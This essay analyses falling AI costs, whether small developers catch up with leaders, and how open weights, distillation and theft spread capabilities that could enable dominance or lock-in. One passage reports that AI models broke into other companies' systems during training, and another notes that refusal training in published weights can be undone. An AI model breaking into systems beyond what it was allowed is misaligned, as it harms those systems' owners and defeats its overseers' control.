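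Ho points out a serious weakness in this evidence. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the authors extrapolated from them to 10²³. The experiments also left out better data and post-training, which may account for most of the recent progress. Data filtering may even favour small developers, since Forethought cites a paper that found it helpful in small training runs and harmful in very large ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and has probably done most to improve reasoning, seems to favour large developers, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward, though nobody has measured this cleanly. The scale effect is therefore a good reason to doubt that the fastest rates apply to small developers, but not to assume that these developers gain nothing.

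### The cost of use

Once somebody has a model, what it can do for them depends on how much they can afford to run it. Guarding a population or designing a space probe might take millions of copies working for months.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the cost of a given AI capability falls. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. This cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

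The cost falls 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies can charge extra for something new until competitors arrive. The price of a capability may therefore not keep falling 13-fold a year over several years. A reader commented under the article that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall may be due to subsidy.

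*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and used statistics to compare models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token (a short piece of text) fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, but it didn't fall in the last six months. Epoch tracks the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu tracks the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A defector can pick the cheapest model, so Epoch's figure is more relevant here. Gundlach and colleagues, who also track the price of a given benchmark performance, find a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

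Zhu also found no clear decline in the cost per completed task. But that result covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, and Zhu says the result can't test Epoch's estimate. Cost per task is still a better measure than price per token, because models differ widely in how many tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou 2026) reports that in 32% of comparisons between two reasoning models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but cost 38% more to use across the study's tasks.

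### How many actors can pay

As an illustration, suppose that a capability costs $1 billion to train today and that 20 actors can pay for it. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so the cost falls about 3.9-fold a year. After five years it has fallen by a factor of 926, to about $1.1 million.

How many actors can pay $1.1 million depends on how many have budgets between that sum and $1 billion. A simple way to describe this is a power law, in which the number of actors able to pay *b* is

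N(b) = 20 × ($1 billion / b)^α

The exponent α expresses how quickly the number of actors able to pay grows as the price falls. If α is 1, a tenfold fall in price multiplies the number of actors by ten, so a 926-fold fall raises it from 20 to about 18,500. If α is ½, the price has to fall a hundredfold to multiply the number by ten. The same fall in price for the same technology then multiplies the number by only about 30, the square root of 926, and raises it to about 600.

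The table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster fall in cost. The slower rate uses the 13-month doubling for small runs, and the faster one uses Ho's tenfold guess. Both include the same hardware gains.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after five years | Able to pay if α = ½ | Able to pay if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | $7.6 million | 230 | 2,600 |
| 3.9-fold | $1.1 million | 600 | 18,500 |
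| 14-fold | $1,900 | 14,700 | 10.8 million |

The power law also breaks down in the last row. Far more than 10.8 million people could find $1,900, so even α = 1 gives too low a number. A curve that describes states and large companies reasonably well probably won't describe households. Five years of 14-fold annual falls may also be unrealistic, because the cost of use falls much more slowly as a capability ages.

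Real budgets may not follow a smooth curve, even among the rich. Suppose that 20 actors can spend $1 billion and 2,000 others can spend $5 million each, with nobody in between. If a capability costs $1 billion at first and its price falls 3.9-fold a year, the number of actors able to pay stays at 20 for almost four years and then jumps to 2,020. Anyone monitoring that number would see no change during those years, although the price was falling steadily.

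## Whether small budgets catch up with the largest

Falling costs let more actors afford a given capability, but the largest developers keep raising their budgets. The leader's advantage is temporary if small developers gain on it. Otherwise, the leader may stay strong enough for a dominance act however cheap AI becomes. Two papers from FutureTech, a research group at MIT, reach different conclusions about whether small developers catch up, because they do on some measures of performance and fall further behind on others.

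### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers. One spends $1,000 on a training run every year, and the paper calls its models "meek". The other also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, roughly as the largest developers did between 2010 and 2022.

The comparison uses *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Loss falls with training compute C according to a scaling law:

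L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The paper uses A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. With an exponent this small, halving the gap between the loss and L₀ takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

Both developers get the same chips and the same algorithms, which improve 1.4-fold and 2.8-fold a year. The effective compute of the fixed budget therefore grows 3.92-fold a year, and that of the growing budget 14-fold. If both start with compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

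ΔL(t) = A·C₀^(−α) × (3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

At the paper's prices $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations, which makes the first factor 0.85. The rest is arithmetic:

| Years | Growing budget | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
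| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

At first both models are far above the floor of 1.7, and extra spending improves them a lot. After some years the expensive model has almost reached the floor and can improve only a little more, while the cheap one is still improving. In slides with the same title as the paper, Thompson describes the turning point as the moment when the $1,000 model starts to improve as fast as the leading one, and then faster.

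That gives the time of the peak. Write a = ln 3.92 = 1.366 and b = ln 14 = 2.639. The gap is widest when the two losses are falling at the same speed:

a·e^(−αat) = b·e^(−αbt)

t = ln(b/a) / (α(b − a)) = 0.658 / (0.155 × 1.273) ≈ 3.34 years

A and C₀ cancel out, so for every budget the gap peaks the same number of years after that budget was the largest anyone was spending. That year was 2017 for $1,000 and 2019 for the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost, so the gap for GPT-2's budget is widest in about 2022. The result is sensitive to α. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older estimate of the scaling law, this formula puts the peak at about nine years (the paper says about ten).

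The experiment in the last row of the table would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year, so nobody will run it. But the leader's advantage would still shrink if spending grew more slowly. In the paper's simulations, a leader whose spending stalls after five years ends up with much the same gap in loss as one whose spending keeps growing, because by then extra compute barely lowers its loss.

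Two models whose losses differ by only 0.09 or 0.01 can still be easy to tell apart for an observer who knows what to look for. The paper estimates how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens required is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which is 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak, 30 after ten years and about 220 after twenty. The paper emphasises this increase, but 220 tokens is still only about a paragraph of text.

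People who only want to run a model catch up much sooner. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that the size of model a user can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year. Since a model ten times larger goes with about 100 times as much training compute, the user's effective compute grows by 9² × 2.8, or about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader. Under these assumptions, the user can soon run the best model available. But somebody else has to train that model and let the user have it, and a defector can't count on that.

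### What the data show so far

The paper's test supports the claim about using models better than the claim about training them. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used a leaderboard kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare the best models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price. They found that the gap in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had shrunk quickly.

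The paper had no compute figures for training, so it used the number of weights in a model as a rough substitute. That number is public only for open models, and it misleads when a developer trains a small model for unusually long or has it imitate a larger one. By this measure the gap was constant or growing, and the paper calls the data inconclusive. A growing gap doesn't refute the theory yet, because models with seven billion weights were at the frontier around 2023 and their gap should peak around 2027. The widest gap in MMLU-Pro scores is harder to reconcile with the theory, since it came in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the training model predicts. A research brief on the paper, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), describes the evidence as suggestive but sparse.

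Open-weight models trailed the frontier by about 7 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in an earlier estimate, and by 8 points since January 2026, so that gap has not been closing. But the companies behind the best open models don't have fixed budgets, so these figures don't settle whether small budgets catch up with the largest.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over that period, and compute accounts for 80–90% of how well frontier models perform. The compute that major developers needed for a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers' models are included. The compute needed to match older frontier models therefore fell quickly, even as the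 newest ones required much more. The data leave out reasoning models, and some compute figures for closed models are outside estimates.

### Meek and mighty metrics

The first paper's conclusion depends on the fact that loss has a floor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens with other measures. Three of its five authors also wrote the first paper.

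Their starting point is a performance metric P(C) that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. They call it *meek* if, for any starting compute C₀ > 0 and any two yearly growth factors b > a > 1,

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

One actor's compute can grow exponentially faster than another's forever, and the difference in their performance still shrinks toward zero. Any other metric of this kind is called *mighty*. On a mighty metric, the gap may grow without limit or settle at a constant size.

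The first theorem is that every metric with an upper limit is meek. Let M be the lowest such limit. Because P never falls, enough compute will bring any actor's score as close to M as one likes. Both actors' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach M and the gap between them shrinks to zero. Test scores out of 100 are one example. The earlier result about loss also follows, since the negative of loss has an upper limit.

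For metrics without a ceiling, the second theorem gives an exact dividing line. Such a metric is meek if and only if

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

There is a technical condition, which is that the slope of P against log log C must eventually move in only one direction.

The double logarithm arises because both actors' compute grows exponentially. After t years, the logarithms of their compute are t·ln b + ln C₀ and t·ln a + ln C₀. The difference between these logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio settles at ln b / ln a. A second logarithm turns this constant ratio into a constant difference, ln(ln b / ln a), which is 0.66 for growth factors of 14 and 3.92. A metric equal to log log C therefore leaves a small permanent gap between the actors. The gap closes if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, and widens if it grows faster and meets the technical condition.

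The function log log C grows so slowly that squaring the amount of compute, say from 10²⁰ operations to 10⁴⁰, raises it by only 0.69. For practical purposes, then, a metric is meek if it has a ceiling and mighty if it doesn't. A third theorem shows that the same metrics count as meek when compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, so the classification would hold even if growth in compute slowed considerably.

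One skill often has both kinds of metric. In chess, a player's strength can be expressed as a number γ such that player i beats player j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Toby Ord suggested picturing a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets. Strength is a mighty metric because it has no obvious ceiling, while the chance of beating a particular human is meek because it can't exceed 100%. A cheap phone can now beat the world champion about as reliably as a supercomputer can, so it has caught up when the opponent is human, but not necessarily when the opponent is the supercomputer.

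### An example with error rates

Suppose that the leader's AI makes a mistake in 0.1% of the steps of a task and a small actor's AI in 1%, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. The longest task that the AI finishes with probability s follows from solving pⁿ = s:

n = ln s / ln p

For s = ½, these formulas give the first two rows of the table. The last two show what happens when both error rates fall a hundredfold.

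| | Error per step | Success on ten steps | Longest task done half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Small actor | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,314 steps |
| Small actor, later | 0.01% | 99.90% | 6,931 steps |

The gap on the ten-step task has shrunk from nearly nine percentage points to less than a tenth of a point. But the leader can still complete tasks ten times as long, and the difference in steps is a hundred times larger than before. An employer who wants ten-step tasks done would stop paying extra for the better AI, while one with a 50,000-step project would still pay for it.

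If anything, the example understates the small actor's disadvantage, because it cuts both error rates equally. If errors per step fall with compute in the same way as loss, and the leader's spending keeps growing 3.57-fold a year, the factor of ten grows by about 22% a year.

The formula for n comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). It assumes that errors are independent and that the AI never corrects itself, and neither assumption is quite true. In the paper's experiment, a model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as the words came up. Even Qwen3-32B, which was nearly perfect on the first word, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's record of earlier turns, it made more mistakes afterwards, but this did not happen with models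 that reason before they answer. The step counts in the table are therefore only illustrative, but more realistic assumptions would not set a maximum task length.

Fogelson and colleagues make the same comparison with figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software tasks and records how long those tasks take people. They start both the frontier and a fixed-budget developer at GPT-4's release in March 2023, and assume the developer follows the frontier's path at 55% of its speed. With their constants, frontier models succeed at 84% of one-hour tasks in autumn 2026 and the fixed-budget developer's models at 50%, rising to 99.97% and 97.4% by early 2033. Over the same years, the tasks frontier models can complete go from about 7 times as long as those the developer's models can complete to over 200 times as long. They call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts.

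### Waiting for a fixed threshold

An act that requires only a fixed level of capability behaves like a bounded metric, because the chance of success can't exceed 100%. Once an actor can build and launch a self-replicating probe, building a better one adds little. Fogelson and colleagues draw the same conclusion about some dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. If most of the harm comes from crossing the threshold, small developers will eventually be able to cause it too.

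Small actors can take a long time to catch up, depending on the size of the project. For a project with 100,000 steps, neither actor has any real chance of success at the error rates in the first two rows of the table. At the later rates, the leader succeeds 37% of the time and the small actor about once in 22,000 attempts. Their chances reach 99.0% and 90.5%, about the same as for the ten-step task at the beginning, only after error rates fall another hundredfold. The gap between large and small actors can therefore be widening for long projects after it has closed for short ones.

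The previous section's arithmetic gave a delay of a few years between the leader and an actor with a much smaller budget. That was for constant budgets. When the leader's budget keeps growing, the delay grows too. An actor whose effective compute grows by a factor of g a year needs ln 14 / ln g times as long as the leader to get from the same starting point to the same level:

| What the small actor gains each year | Leader arrives in year 5 | Leader arrives in year 10 |
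|---|---|---|
| All shared progress (3.92-fold) | 9.7 years | 19 years |
| Better chips, and algorithms that improve 1.9-fold (2.66-fold in all) | 13.5 years | 27 years |
| Better chips only (1.4-fold) | 39 years | 78 years |

The second row uses the 13-month doubling for small training runs from the previous section. Progress may be slower still in very small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that in runs of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. At that rate, about 1.35-fold a year, the small actor would arrive after about 21 and 41 years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that this could change if compute became scarce, because researchers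 would then have more reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of small runs.

The third row shows what would happen if the leading developers kept every new method secret. Both MIT papers assume that everyone gets the new methods. Fogelson and colleagues admit that this is a simplification and that secrecy could slow small developers down, but they say the theorems still hold as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. That is true, but it doesn't help much with planning for the next 20 years. Mertens and colleagues found that secret and shared techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall in compute among major developers. In their data, the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as the small developers did. The real outcome is probably somewhere between the first row and the third.

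The growth of the leader's budget is also limited. Five more years of 3.57-fold annual growth would turn a $2 billion training run into one costing over $1 trillion, and Fogelson and colleagues point out that spending can keep growing only if revenue does. Once the leader's budget levels off, the delay stops growing, and shared progress brings the small actor to each new level a fixed number of years after the leader. The long delays in the table are therefore most plausible for thresholds that the leader reaches while its budget is still growing fast.

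### When only the ranking matters

The outcome of a contest for dominance depends on how the actors' scores compare. Fogelson and colleagues call measures based on such comparisons *positional* and say that their theorems don't cover them. The theorems concern functions of one actor's compute, whereas a ranking depends on everyone's, and a slight improvement can move an actor from second place to first. Even if all scores are approaching the same ceiling, the leader is still ahead by some amount at any given time, which may be enough if the winner takes everything.

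How much a small lead is worth depends on luck. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the leader's chance of winning a logistic function of its lead, Δ, and of the uncertainty about the technology, σ. In the standard form of such a function,

P(leader wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With a lead of 0.1 and an uncertainty (σ) of 1, the leader wins 52% of the time. If σ falls to 0.01, the same lead wins more than 99.99% of the time. As σ approaches zero, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, however small the lead.

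*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the advantage of having more compute in a real contest, though only a board game. Jones trained about 200 AI models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. The odds would be the same if each side drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won.

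The toy contest and the table of losses give very different results for the $1,000 developer and its growing rival. After 3.3 years the rival has 70 times as much compute and wins 98.6% of the time. After ten years it has 340,000 times as much and the small developer almost never wins, although the gap in loss has by then fallen to less than half its peak. Two models can therefore become nearly identical at predicting text while one beats the other almost every time. *Meek Models* acknowledges that in competitive settings an opponent with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling ahead.

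In the board game Hex, more compute stops helping once both sides play perfectly. On a nine-by-nine board, one graphics card could train a perfect player in under three hours, but adding one row and one column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. World politics has no fixed board, and its players can change the rules, so the weaker side is unlikely to catch up soon through perfect play.

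A small lead in AI might still give little advantage outside a game. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), military strength may continue to depend mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and a decisive advantage may take a lead big enough to undermine an opponent's nuclear deterrent. Such a lead could be hard to establish, particularly since rivals who saw it coming might sabotage or attack the leader. This is a good objection to the idea that whoever is a month ahead wins everything, but it applies much less to an actor with a fixed budget, whose disadvantage in compute grows every year.

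Resisters can also combine, but fixed-budget actors don't add much to a coalition. After ten years, it would take 340,000 of the $1,000 developers to match the growing developer's compute, so resistance to a takeover would have to come mainly from other large actors.

Some acts belong partly to each kind. For example, sending a probe to a nearby star becomes positional if others are racing for the same star. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about attacks. Reproducing a known software vulnerability takes a certain level of skill, but the number of targets an attacker can hit has no obvious ceiling, and success against defenders who adapt depends on how good they are. The same goes for an attempt to cause human extinction.

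Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the years in which the largest developers have a clear advantage a "governance window". Regulators then have only a few companies to watch, and trusted developers can work out safety procedures before everybody has similar models. They also warn that small groups could use the same years to accumulate power. If a deliberation period fell in these years, the fewest actors could carry out a fixed-threshold act, but an attempt at dominance would have its best chance of success.

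Export controls on chips could keep a rival behind in a contest for dominance for as long as they remain in force. But they only delay an act that requires a fixed level of capability, because a restricted actor whose chips and algorithms improve at all will still reach that level eventually, unless the methods it needs stay secret or somebody stops it first.

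## Open weights, imitation and theft

Training a model from scratch is the slow way for a small actor to reach a given level of AI. In the earlier example, the individual who waited 8.5 years for Capability X could have had it within months if a richer developer had published the weights of a good enough model. An actor can also train a cheaper model to imitate a better one, or steal the better one's weights.

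### Getting a model without paying for its development

Published weights are free to download, so an actor pays only to run the model. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion weights. The news site Forkast reports that the files take up 1.4 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model requires far more expensive equipment.

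Actors without such equipment can rent it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had several models attack a simulated company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. It cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Some real attacks are also affordable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

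*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a better one, as with the small model DistilBERT. The imitator pays for its own training run and for many queries to the better model. It may also have to hide the distillation, because developers try to prevent it. One accusation by Anthropic involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Forkast. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

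An imitator can copy only what appears in the better model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If Fable refuses to write attacks, its outputs contain few attacks to learn from.

The cost of stealing weights depends on the developer's security and has no fixed relation to the cost of training, so cheaper chips don't directly change it. A thief might also get an unreleased model, which can't be downloaded or imitated. A theft normally adds one actor able to lock in values, unless the thief publishes the weights. AI could make theft easier. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. But developers can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own security, so it is unclear whether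 thieves or developers will gain more.

A developer that only rents out access to a model can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that developers who publish the weights permanently lose these controls, because people can copy and share the files and run the model where nobody can monitor it. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but anyone with the weights can often easily undo that training. If humanity agreed in 2035 to deliberate, the agreement could stop developers from publishing new models, but it couldn't take back models that people had already downloaded.

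### How far open models are behind

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open model, 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368 by then.

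Epoch AI averages the gap between open and closed models over several months instead of measuring it on one day. On its general capabilities index, the best open models have been an average of four months behind closed models since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. On its separate index of cyber skills, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

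AISI used two kinds of test for the estimate it published in July 2026. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally take ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. The second was the simulated company network, which has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

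Two other sources estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* covers 17 tests. For each test, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

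| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
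| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from which skill is tested. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release. But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its cyber capabilities, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On a test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

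Developers can also inflate their models' scores by training on questions from well-known tests, or on very similar ones. This may be why open models do so much worse when the questions are private. The LessWrong post suggests that the lag on real work is probably longer still. It also mentions a bias in the other direction, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose setup may slightly weaken them.

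The measured lag also depends on the day chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, just because 29 days had passed. Kimi K3 had come out in late July, about 100 days before K3.1 Pro. If no other open model had overtaken K3 in between, the lag would have grown from 95 days to more than six months, then dropped to 64 days when K3.1 Pro came out. Lags measured on release days are therefore shorter than averages over time.

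All these estimates give the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched. Nobody can know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead until an open model catches up. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will quickly match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

It isn't clear whether the lag is getting shorter. AISI found that it was, at least for cyber skills. According to the LessWrong post, it was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the lag grows and shrinks in cycles, which could reconcile the two findings. A leading company finds a new method, such as training models to reason, and jumps ahead until others work out how it was done. In each of the three cycles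 so far, open models took half as long to catch up as in the one before. Three cycles are not many, but the pattern would explain why the answer depends on when someone measures the lag.

A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much happens in each month. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. That is fewer months than before, but Zvi added that "the months are denser now".

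### Models that nobody outside has seen

Researchers start measuring the lag when a closed model is released because they can't test it earlier. But companies finish models before releasing them, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally until April and then sells access to it, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the company had a seven-month lead over everyone who relies on open weights.

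Developers of open models also withhold the weights at first, though often only briefly. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later.

The months when a company keeps its best model private matter most for dominance acts, because the company can use the model to strengthen its position while outsiders still underestimate it. For fixed-threshold acts, this period only delays when many others get the capability.

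### Publishing a model without its dangerous skills

Moonshot tried to publish a strong model that would be less useful to attackers. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%.

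Kimi K3, the previous model, solved 33.3% of the tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have improved on that by 57.2 points, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking also depends heavily on general software skill, and K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. An attacker could also choose another model, such as DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which solves 85.7% of the tasks by Moonshot's count. And anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

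Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what attackers could already do, a more modest goal than making the model harmless. The cuts may well have achieved this aim, because the best closed models are still more capable.

In August 2026, Z.ai instead delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access first so that they could prepare. A researcher whom Baptista and Chen interviewed for Reuters knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The precaution was reasonable. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models on a test of finding known flaws. By October, Epoch AI listed it as the top open model for cyber skills.

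Filtering would be much less effective against most forms of lock-in. A developer can leave out texts about malware or viruses because they are a small and recognisable part of the training data. But designing a self-replicating probe mostly takes engineering, planning and persistence, and a model without those skills would be of little use to anyone.

### The American debate over restrictions

Kimi K3 started a dispute in Washington because it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Officials considered ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright, including security warnings and limits on government purchasing, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had already considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required American companies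 to get a licence to use their technology.

Much of the industry objected to restrictions on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) names Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI among dozens of companies that signed a letter opposing them, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted by Microsoft. The signatories wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal measures.

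Anthropic didn't sign. Its head, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He instead wanted to keep advanced chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The government has so far been lenient. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that its plan for testing advanced models before release, which it showed to companies in August, leaves out open models. The tests are voluntary and cover closed American models with the strongest cyber skills. Xinhua adds that open models might have to undergo the tests later if they make a breakthrough. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on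 the Entity List over distillation and had no general policy on it. It was relying more on purchasing bans and on competition from American open models.

The exemption is odd in one respect because a test before release is most useful for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. But open models are usually months behind closed ones, so testers have often already seen the same skills in a closed model. This would no longer be true if an open model took the lead.

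A ban on use by American companies would have reduced Moonshot's sales, but a defector in another country could still have downloaded the weights. China has more influence over which weights are available, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. In October it proposed export controls on AI technology that generates malware and on tools that find software flaws. If these rules ever covered model weights, they could slow publication more than anything Washington has considered.

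### More able actors, or fewer dominant ones

The case against open weights follows from the existence of fixed-threshold acts. Anyone who can run an open model gains its capabilities, including actors that no developer would accept as customers. Judging by a warning described in Lawfare, a site about law and security, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, apparently no longer believes that anyone can keep strong AI hacking skills out of the wrong hands. Because a single developer can release such a model, the caution of all the others may only delay its spread.

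The case for open weights is that they make it harder for one company to dominate. If only two or three companies have advanced AI, one of them could end up controlling it, and much else as a result. Mozilla draws a comparison with the early web, where it says an open community kept any one company from owning the "front door". Open models also put pressure on the leading laboratories' income. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear among investors that cheap open models will wipe out these laboratories' profits, making it harder for them to keep raising their training budgets. Outsiders can also examine an open model's weights for secret loyalties to a few people.

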